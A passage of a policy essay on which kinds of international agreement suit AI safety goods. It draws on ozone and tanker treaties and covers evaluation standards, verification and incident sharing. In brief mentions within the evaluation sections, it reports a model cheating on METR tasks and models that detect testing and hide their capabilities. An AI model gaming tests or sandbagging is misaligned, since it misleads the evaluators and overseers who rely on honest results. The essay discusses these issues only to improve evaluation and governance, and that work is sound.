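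Even if governments are patient, it is doubtful that the remaining members would carry out the threat to stop cooperating. After one country leaves the ten-country treaty, each of the other nine still gets 41.5 if they all keep cooperating, but only 9.5 if they all stop. They therefore have a strong reason to forgive the departure and renegotiate. In his 1999 article, Barrett points out that treaty members renegotiate all the time, and that full cooperation among three or more countries may no longer be possible once the theory accounts for this.

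Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, a result he calls depressing. Larger obligations make cheating more tempting, so they require heavier penalties, which usually also hurt the countries that impose them. Negotiators can avoid this problem by asking for less. By 2008 nearly every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions.

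A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. Barrett prefers "broad but shallow" treaties to "narrow but deep" ones for problems like climate change, where the total cost of supplying the good falls as more countries take part.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

One solution is to tie the public good to something that members can deny to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, for example, banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them with non-members.

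The three-country example of aggregate effort shows what such a ban can do. A contribution costs 4 and is worth 3 to every country, so staying out is always better by 1. Now suppose that each trading partner is worth 1 to a country, and that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. One country's payoffs become:

| | Neither of the others joins | One of them joins | Both join |
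|---|---|---|---|
| **This country joins** | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| **This country stays out** | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A country now does better by joining if both others have joined. The countries therefore face a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where everybody joins and one where nobody does. If a trading partner were worth less than 0.5, the ban would be too weak and every country would go back to free riding.

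With ten countries and otherwise the same numbers, a country gains by joining once six of the other nine have joined. Negotiators can protect early joiners by writing this tipping point into the treaty, so that its obligations begin only when enough countries have ratified. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports that the Montreal Protocol used a minimum level of participation in this way. It also cites evidence that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

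The protocol began with 24 countries in 1987 and eventually reached every member of the United Nations, as *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports. The members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because the members had their own reasons to carry it out. If the members had cut production while other countries did not, manufacturing would have shifted to those countries, which economists call leakage. A ban on imports would have helped prevent this.

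Financial help for developing countries also mattered. From 1990, rich countries paid these countries' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. This made the threat of sanctions fairer, because a poor country could avoid them without bearing the cost of complying.

The circumstances were also unusually good, as Barrett acknowledges, and negotiators with a harder problem cannot recreate them by copying the trade ban. Ozone depletion harmed every country, mostly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made the chemicals were best placed to sell the substitutes.

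Trade sanctions can fail because the countries they target may retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that linking trade to contributions to a public good then becomes a coordination problem at best. At worst, free riding continues and a trade war begins. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which players voted on whether to impose such a link. Groups tried it more often but succeeded less when a single player could impose it than when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. They did better overall under the majority rule.

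Groups may also fail to see the advantage of changing the game. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, players could choose between an ordinary free-riding problem and a game in which everyone wants to contribute once enough others do. Many groups kept choosing the free-riding problem, and they did worse than those that switched.

### Oil tankers and the choice of what to regulate

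Tanker owners faced two kinds of rule under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, and they obeyed one much better than the other. Both were equally binding and applied to the same countries over the same years, so none of those factors can explain the difference in compliance.

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. The water picked up the oil left on the walls, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) puts the discharge at about 0.4% of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage.

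One MARPOL rule limited the oil a tanker could discharge on a single ballast voyage to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, about a sixtieth of what tankers had been dumping. Further limits applied near coasts and to each mile travelled, and states had to police them from ships and aircraft. Only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute discharges farther out. The oil industry supported these limits, which looked cheap and would have eliminated nearly all of the pollution if everyone had complied.

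The other rule was an equipment standard that required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast, so that the water never touched the oil. Those built after 1982 also had to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Most shipping states objected. Separate tanks added $5 million to a tanker's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. These states accepted the rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

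Mitchell (1994) found in *Regime design matters* that the equipment rule, which required tankers to have separate tanks, produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance" than the discharge limits, although a comparison of costs would have favoured the limits. Any port inspector could see whether a tanker had the tanks, and the port could detain it if it did not. Governments could use their existing inspection systems. Once a ship was built with separate tanks, there was little opportunity to break the equipment rule, whereas captains could break the discharge limits on any voyage.

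Coastal states had good reason to turn away tankers that might pollute their beaches. A tanker also needs to use many ports, so its owner gained more from complying as more ports required the equipment. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore describe the tanker standard, like the Montreal Protocol, as a tipping arrangement.

### Is there a similar lever for AI?

An AI agreement would need a point at which members can check compliance and a reason for them to turn away those that fail. Entry to a large market is the obvious candidate for that checkpoint, since a developer that wants to sell its model there is a bit like a tanker owner who wants to use a port. If safety rules raise costs and business moves to countries without them, members also have a commercial reason to keep untested products out.

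However, a country that detains one tanker can get oil from another, whereas a country that shuts out the most capable AI model may put its own companies at a disadvantage. A threat to deny market access is therefore more credible against a mediocre developer than against the leading one. It also gives countries no leverage over a developer that uses a dangerous model internally and never sells it. Once somebody has published an open-weight model, countries can't stop it at the border as they can a ship.

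Extending the restriction to everything made with the help of an untested model would probably not be feasible. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators considered a similar ban on products made using ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and dropped it when experts judged it unworkable.

Advanced AI chips might offer better leverage. They are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and the countries where those companies operate could require buyers to accept inspections. Like the tanker rule, this would control equipment instead of conduct. But separate tanks physically keep oil out of ballast water, whereas a chip does much the same work whether it is training a safe model or a dangerous one, so an inspector could confirm where the chips are without learning what they are used for.

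It would also give a few countries a lot of power over the rest. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions lack legitimacy if they enforce an unfair agreement, and may provoke retaliation. A country without access to chips could well see a safety inspection as an excuse to hold it back, and try to make its own.

AI has partial equivalents of the measures that worked against ozone depletion and oil pollution. They put the most pressure on developers that need foreign customers or hardware, and the least on a leading developer with a large home market.

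### The case for non-binding agreements

Such leverage is hard to build, so negotiators may prefer a non-binding text. They do not have to wait for national parliaments to ratify it, and they can revise it when a new model makes an old test too easy. Governments that would refuse a legal duty may also accept a recommendation.

Countries may also promise more when a standard carries no penalties. As Barrett points out, penalties for non-compliance can make countries want weaker obligations, so that they never face the penalties. And a standard can have consequences without being law, as it has for countries that failed to meet the Financial Action Task Force's non-binding standards against money laundering.

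Shared standards are easier to revise than treaties, but the difference can be exaggerated. The members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted or amended it seven times in its first eleven years, while the Kyoto Protocol was only just entering its implementation phase at the same age. A treaty can evidently keep up with a technology if its members want it to, though this is easier when they already agree on their goals.

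Non-binding agreements offer no remedy when countries' interests diverge. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own emission targets, which are not legally binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the world would warm by 3.2°C by 2100 even if every country met its pledge, far above the agreement's goals. Some countries' policies fell short even of these pledges. Legally binding targets might not have done better. Canada missed its binding target under the Kyoto Protocol by a wide margin, and neither agreement gave countries much reason to bear the cost of cutting emissions.

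Conditional promises are one alternative to a binding treaty. Suppose that two countries can each cut emissions by one unit at a cost of 4, and that each unit cut is worth 3 to each country. Neither will cut alone, because it would lose 1. But if one promises to match every unit the other cuts, the other will cut, because it spends 4 and gains 6. Both end up 2 better off. Molina and colleagues show, in a more general model, that such promises lower emissions and benefit both countries without a central authority.

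Once the first country has made its cut, the second has a reason to break its promise, because doing so would save it 4 and lose it only 3. The model assumes that countries keep these commitments, and its proof covers only two countries. An agreement of this kind needs something to make the promise believable. A legal duty might help a little, and a way to observe each cut before making the next would probably help more.

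Governments sometimes want a binding treaty for a mainly domestic reason. A leader who expects to lose power may want to constrain her successors, and Harstad describes treaties as one way to do it. A future government can still withdraw, but it has to do so publicly and explain itself, whereas a voluntary standard is easier to abandon quietly.

### Five questions for choosing an instrument

The theory and the two cases suggest a procedure for deciding what kind of agreement a safety good needs.

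1. What exactly is the good, and who has to do what to supply it?
2. How do the contributions combine?
3. Would a party gain by cheating if all the others complied?
4. Can members withhold the benefits from outsiders?
5. Can the others observe whether a party complies?

The third question matters most. If the answer is no, a treaty would add little because nobody needs a penalty. If it is yes, the answers to the last two questions show whether members can respond.

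| Answers | What they point to |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains by cheating if the others comply | A shared standard; for a weakest-link good, also a way to assure countries that the others will comply, and help for those that cannot afford to |
| The best single effort is enough, and one country would pay for it alone | No agreement, beyond settling who acts |
| The best single effort is enough, but no country would pay for it alone | An agreement to share the cost, often a treaty |
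| Cheating pays, others can observe it, and members can withhold the benefits | A club that gives access in return for compliance |
| Cheating pays, others can observe it, but members cannot withhold the benefits | A binding treaty with a penalty or payment attached |
| Cheating pays, and others cannot observe it | No reliable agreement yet; find a duty that others can check, or pay for better verification |

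The categories overlap in practice. A club may need a treaty to set out its members' rights, as the WTO does. Nobody could exclude a country from the ozone layer's protection, so the Montreal Protocol's negotiators restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made the treaty work partly like a club.

Tankers show why the procedure has to start with an exact description. If the good is "less oil in the sea", every ship's discharge counts towards the total, and a captain saves trouble by dumping and may not be seen, which leads to the bottom row of the table. If the good is instead "tankers with separate ballast tanks", an owner would still save $5 million by cheating, but any port can see whether a ship has the tanks and refuse to let it leave without them, so this duty can support a treaty with a real penalty.

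A common mistake is to classify a proposal as a whole when its parts need different kinds of agreement. A proposal for "international AI evaluations", for example, may include both a common test and a promise not to release models that fail it. Countries have little reason to cheat on the test, because using it gives them results that others can understand. They have more reason to break the promise, because keeping it may mean withholding a profitable model while their rivals sell theirs. Negotiators who treat the two as one good will either add enforcement that the test does not need or leave the promise unenforced.

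A good also doesn't need a treaty just because it is global. GPS benefits users all over the world, but the United States had its own reasons to build it and didn't need other countries to share the cost.

The answers can be wrong, or change, and a government may refuse to join because it sincerely thinks a risk is exaggerated. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders. Sanctions may also change the behaviour of a country that has no interest in the good, but he doubts that this would be fair. Governments disagree about the size of the danger from AI, so it will often be hard to tell whether a country that refuses to join is free riding or has no interest in the good.

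### Instruments and government positions in late 2026

The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to a general AI treaty. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. But states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. Each party can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies by other means. The parties report to each other on what they have done, and any of them can leave on about three months' notice. The convention has no trade measure or fund to make a reluctant state join. It is binding law, but judged by the third question, it would do little to restrain a government that gained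 by cheating.

The European Union's AI Act is formally weaker because it binds no foreign state, but in practice it has more force against foreign companies. A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the act's rules wherever the company is based, and developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is the nearest existing equivalent of port inspection, and it has the same limits. It is strongest where a company wants European customers, and the act exempts military systems and models that developers use only for research before release.

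The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. A voluntary accord may be enough for measures that companies would want to take anyway, or that help them only if their competitors take them too. It gives much less protection against a company that sees an advantage in dropping a costly safeguard.

Governments disagree about how much further to go. Twenty countries and the European Union have called for human control of AI, while the United States, speaking at the UN Security Council, has rejected centralised control. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the technology companies' own warnings justify urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

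The American position is a serious obstacle to any treaty that depends on a world regulator, including some proposed limits on development, but it is less of an obstacle to most of the instruments discussed here. The Montreal Protocol and the tanker rules relied on countries acting at their own borders for their own reasons, not on a world government. A government can reject centralised control and still adopt a common test, refuse entry to an unsafe product, or join an agreement that it prefers to keep. If a good requires the United States itself to hold back, though, other countries would have to offer it something it wants more than the freedom to go ahead.

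## Safety research and evaluation standards

The term "AI evaluation" usually covers three activities that countries could agree on separately: inventing ways to find out whether a model is dangerous or to make it less so, using the same test methods across countries so that results can be compared, and withholding models that do badly. The five questions for choosing an instrument have different answers for each activity.

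| | Discovering methods | Using the same methods | Acting on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to do what?** | One capable team finds a method and releases it | Developers and testers run the same tests and report in the same format | A developer or its government holds back a model that fails |
| **How do contributions combine?** | Close to single best effort | Coordination | Mutual restraint |
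| **Does cheating pay if the others comply?** | There is little to cheat on, but each country would like another to pay | Seldom | Yes, if the model would bring in money or a strategic lead |
| **Can members withhold the benefits?** | Until somebody publishes the method | Partly, by refusing to recognise outsiders' results | They can refuse market access, but cannot keep the extra safety to themselves |
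| **Can others observe compliance?** | They see only what a team publishes | Yes, if they can repeat the test | They can see a release, but not easily a model's use inside a company |
| **What this points to** | National funding, with shared costs for the most expensive projects | A shared standard | A club with conditions on market access, or a treaty with a penalty |

### Paying for discoveries

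Blomquist and colleagues' examples of single-best-effort goods are robustness techniques, which make models harder to trick, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification. They suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems. Most research is more accurately called "better-shot", because a second team's checks usually add something.

Leading developers have commercial reasons to do some of this work, since customers do not want a model that ignores instructions. Governments are more likely to have to pay for research that does not help develop a product, and for experiments that need very large models and the computers to run them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It was modelled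 on CERN and on ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together. They warned that developers might not share their best models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

The second weakness is serious if research depends on the best single effort. Suppose progress depends only on the size of the best team, and an international project hires 20 of a leading company's 50 safety researchers and adds 10 from elsewhere. The best team in the world has shrunk from 50 to 30, even though more people now work on safety. A fund that supported existing teams would avoid this, but it would also give public money to rich companies.

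Joint projects can also be slow. The international fusion project ITER is nine years behind schedule. Private fusion companies are on course to overtake it, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

### Why an owner may keep a safety method secret

If a developer keeps a safety method secret, the method makes only that developer's models safer. The developer may have good reason for secrecy, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

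Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that also improves capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely and makes the model better at what customers want. Testing methods can also improve capabilities. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need techniques that draw out its best performance. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues report that developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

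Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and try to sort safety research into two groups. Researchers can share tools for detecting harmful content, incident response procedures, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms without making anyone's models much more powerful. Capability is harder to separate from alignment research (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), reliability improvements, and methods for supervising systems whose work people struggle to check. Evaluation falls into both groups, because a testing protocol is easy to share but an evaluation that relies on sophisticated AI reasoning may not be.

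Suppose a country is deciding whether to publish a method that it has already developed and uses at home. If rivals used the method too, the country would gain 3 from the lower risk of accidents abroad but lose 5 in advantage because the rivals' models would improve. It therefore keeps the method to itself. If its researchers can separate out a part that brings 2 in safety and gives away only 1 in advantage, the country gains by publishing that part, even without a treaty.

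The United States similarly shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Anyone funding safety research for the whole world also has to guard against what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing", in which developers describe gains in capability as progress on safety. An international fund that accepted such claims would help pay for the AI race it was meant to make safer.

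### Which research can rivals do together?

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, described four risks of joint research between rival countries, using the United States and China as their main case. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

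They then assess four areas: verification (for example, of how much computing power a developer used to train a model), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and research software) and evaluations. The table summarizes their assessment.

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
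| **Verification** | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable, if it covers only facts both sides know | Yes, for instance about hardware or the security of a data centre | Yes, through a backdoor that lets a state fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Hardly | Hardly | Avoidable, by leaving out sensitive topics | Not directly, though states may steer the text to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Less likely, because all partners have access | Sometimes | Yes, through tampering or misuse of computing power |
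| **Evaluations** | Only indirectly, if developers chase the score | Yes, through techniques for drawing out performance | Yes, in areas such as cyberattacks | Little for shared datasets, more for joint tests of a model |

Verification and protocols ranked highest. Protocols mostly write down what the participants already know, so there is little to leak. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. For example, an inspector who checks that a developer trained a model on one particular dataset learns less than one who tries to find out what data the developer used. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle to military reconnaissance by letting members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

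Verification research also benefits more than most from joint work, because a state is more likely to trust a verification tool it helped build. In the Joint Verification Experiment during the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the paper leaves the size of the benefits for others to study. Verification's lead over evaluations also looks fairly small, because verification carries two risks of its own. The paper suggests developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in them, which would help against backdoors but would do little to stop an inspector from learning how a data centre protects itself. Still, verification research would be a sensible priority even if it were no safer than the alternatives, because any treaty with penalties depends on it.

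Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most of the American papers have no foreign co-author.

### What a missing standard costs

Even after researchers find a way to test models, others can still apply it differently. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, and has the model attempt the same tasks.

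In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by passing without doing the task as intended. The horizon is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and this scoring decision changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody should take the highest figure literally.

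Even when nobody cheats, results can vary with the software used to run a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the puzzle and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two of the foundation's scores for GPT-6 Astra, both from the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view.

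Suppose two governments agree to take extra precautions with any model whose time horizon exceeds 40 hours. If one uses the scoring rule that gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours and the other uses the rule that gave it 71 hours, only the second will take precautions with that model. Each could accuse the other of bad faith, although both had complied with the agreement.

Which of these numbers to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, and it is the better figure for comparing different companies' models. A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should pay more attention to 99.9%, since attackers will build the best harness they can. A useful standard therefore has to specify what the test is for, as well as how to run and score it.

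If every country adopted the same poor test, they would all miss the same danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a result beyond the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents. These limits are an argument for common reporting formats now and for caution about fixing a single test for many years.

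A shared test may also stop working once it is widely distributed. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the American government's AI testing centre, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on familiar questions without being equally good at others. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the company's DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on processes with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale withholds the data so that models cannot be trained on it.

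Testers can share a method while keeping the questions secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme in July 2026 that does this. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme provides common data, metrics and scoring, and runs models on datasets that their developers cannot use for training. Whoever runs the test controls the questions, which makes them a club good, while the scoring rules can remain public. An international version would need several countries to trust whoever held the questions.

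### Aggregate effort or coordination?

Blomquist and colleagues classify standards for assessing safety as an aggregate-effort good, which would make them hard to enforce. In Barrett's scheme, standards are a coordination good and need little enforcement. A government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on AI testing would get opposite advice from the two.

Blomquist and colleagues give "regulatory flight" as the reason, meaning that developers move their work to places with less burdensome rules. They compare AI standards with the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. Their argument is sound for limits on what developers may do but weaker for standards on how to measure a model, because a developer gains little by moving abroad to avoid a common scoring method.

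The earlier coordination example shows the difference. A country whose two partners have adopted a common test gets 5 by adopting it too and 3 by keeping its own. Suppose the three also promise to block any model that fails, and a country that quietly lets such models through attracts business worth 3. A country that uses the test then gets 5 if it keeps the promise and 8 if it breaks it. It will break the promise unless the riskier models do it more than 3 worth of harm. But it will keep using the test, because doing so still leaves it 2 better off than using its own method.

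Barrett's category fits the test. The category Blomquist and colleagues use describes the problem with acting on the result, although mutual restraint describes that problem a little better.

A shared testing standard may need a treaty behind it if the test is a burden. If testing delays a release by months, a developer may well relocate to avoid it. Negotiators can reduce this risk by having one test replace several. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from electrical engineering, where the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has its testing bodies review one another's work and does not allow countries to repeat a test. A manufacturer that accepts the common test therefore saves money.

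Countries can also agree that they want a common standard and still disagree about whose method it should be. In the example, switching methods lowers a country's payoff by 4. If one country's method becomes the standard, that country gets 9 because it doesn't have to switch, while the other two get 5. All three prefer this to keeping separate methods, which gives them 3 each, but each wants its own method to be the standard.

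China has put more effort into this contest than most. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking large general-purpose models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a state-backed Chinese academy is leading work to turn it into a testing system. The chair of an ITU group on cybersecurity standards complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese friends "have planned it".

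Writing the standard can bring commercial power as well as convenience. World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade direct countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have used these rules to justify imposing ITU standards that suit them on foreign companies in China, but consider such misuse the exception. A treaty would not remove the conflict over standards, since negotiators would still have to choose a method. Having different countries lead on different tests might ease it.

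### Who is writing the common methods

The main group of government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute, which is part of NIST, also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

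The network started with trial runs, including one in which members tested models using software from two of their own institutes, the British *Inspect* and the Singaporean *Moonshot*. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute also lists open questions, including how to evaluate AI agents.

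Guidance is reasonable for this good because an institute that ignored it would mainly make its own results harder to use. The larger weakness is that China is not a member of the network. If the network and the Chinese-led ITU project produce different tests, a developer that sells in both markets may have to run both sets of tests, and governments will still be unable to compare some of the most capable models.

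Older standards organisations are working on AI too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which national standards bodies vote, has published more than 24,500 standards across many industries. Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had begun to set norms for AI, but with little oversight or certification. The two organisations have since published a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that auditors can use to certify companies. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but does not set a minimum score that a model must reach.

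The EU gives its standards more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but this usually takes more work.

Researchers have done better than governments at bringing China and the West into the same process. The second Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), written after a meeting in May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It ranks research problems but sets no rules. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may therefore hide what it can do.

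The authors argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits everyone, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This is plausible for priorities but rather optimistic for results, because the study they cite by Bucknall and colleagues found substantial risks in some kinds of evaluation.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the science of detecting AI-generated images of child abuse and similar material is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. An agreement to use the same detection tools and labels would therefore help more than additional research funding.

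Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at a UN summit in July 2026 that binding global rules on AI are essentially out of reach for now. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi called standards the most practical place to begin. Stokel-Walker quotes the head of the IEC as saying that companies gain credibility and access to markets from standards. Those benefits may well be enough to get companies to adopt common test methods without a treaty.

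### When a model fails the test

Even with good tests and agreed methods, a developer can still ignore the results. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them.

A test for a dangerous capability can even make matters slightly worse. Bucknall and colleagues point out that anyone who wants the capability can use a precise measure of it to track their progress. If one government holds a model back because of its score, another country's army may want the model for the same reason.

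Governments can act without an agreed standard. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would approve early customers one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but pointed out that the government had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Without such standards, developers cannot plan for a decision like this, and foreign governments cannot tell whether to follow it.

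The White House then finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House accord of September, in which companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, is also voluntary. WUSF reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have an unequal relationship with the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company can choose its evaluator and decide how much access to give.

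Common tests let outsiders see when a developer releases a model despite a result that should have stopped it, but they do not remove the profit from doing so. Removing that profit requires consequences for the developer or its country, whether the duty is to delay a release or, more ambitiously, not to develop models beyond a certain limit.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose using trade to enforce compliance. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones.

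1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and agree with others on minimum standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has written the standards into its law and is able to enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of AI products from uncertified ones, along with other goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries.
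5. After some time to prepare, each country has to apply these restrictions itself in order to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with free riding on enforcement. A trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it, so each country would prefer that the others enforce it. Suppose there are four certified countries, enforcing the ban costs each of them 1, and trade with each fellow member is worth 1. A country that refused to enforce the ban would save 1 but lose its certificate and trade worth 3. Enforcement therefore becomes the default, and countries would have to act together to avoid it.

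According to the paper, the arrangement could break down. If two of the four countries left, each remaining member would save 1 and lose 1 by not enforcing the ban, so it would have no net incentive to enforce it. Losing a single country with a large market would do similar damage.

Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not punish anyone, but the American aviation authority can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Shipping has a similar system, and ports enforce it, as they did the tanker standard.

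Certifying countries also reduces the need for foreign inspectors to enter a company's laboratories, because each country's own regulator would license its developers and the organisation would judge the regulator. This matters to countries with leading developers, which fear that an international body could be used to steal technology, as apparently happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

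Trager and colleagues say the scheme does not need a treaty to give anyone new powers, because each country would act through its own trade law. They note that neither ISO nor ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names, was created by a treaty. Aviation fits this argument less well, since ICAO was created by a 1944 treaty.

There is some evidence that trade measures make international rules more effective. A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects, and that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance were more likely to succeed. Part of the difference may come from selection, because governments may attach trade measures mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

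The ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains looks like the weakest part of the proposal. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, and the Montreal Protocol's negotiators dropped a comparable ban. A ban that covered only AI models and services would be more realistic, although the authors acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The proposal also excludes military AI, on the grounds that progress there would be slower.

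Agreement among the great powers may be harder to get than it was for aviation. Trager and colleagues note that those powers had broadly similar interests in aviation and in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but that their interests in regulating AI diverge somewhat. They suggest that a smaller group could start and expand later. It could begin by certifying only that each member has a working regulator and uses the common tests, and postpone deciding which test results should keep a model off the market.

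## Incident sharing

Unlike tests, incident reports show what models have done in conditions that nobody planned for, and other developers can learn from them without repeating the same mistakes. Incident sharing includes three goods with quite different incentives, though governments usually discuss it as one proposal.

A common report format lets readers compare an accident in Seoul with one in San Francisco. Like a common test, it is a coordination good, because a developer that used its own format would mostly make its reports harder to use.

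The shared pool of incident reports is an aggregate-effort good, because each report adds to what everyone can learn. Every developer would rather read other developers' reports than write its own.

An urgent warning about a harm in progress is close to a weakest-link good, because often only one party knows about the harm. Suppose six developers each have one emergency, and each is 95% likely to warn the others in time. The chance that all six give a timely warning is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If one of the six is only 50% likely to do so, the chance falls to about 39%.

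A warning differs from a pure weakest-link good in two ways. First, if outsiders can see the harm for themselves, one alert observer is enough, so the silence of the party responsible matters much less. Second, admitting a failure brings blame, so that party may prefer silence even if it is certain that everyone else would speak up. Assurance about others' behaviour is therefore not enough to make it report.

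### Six developers and a pool of reports

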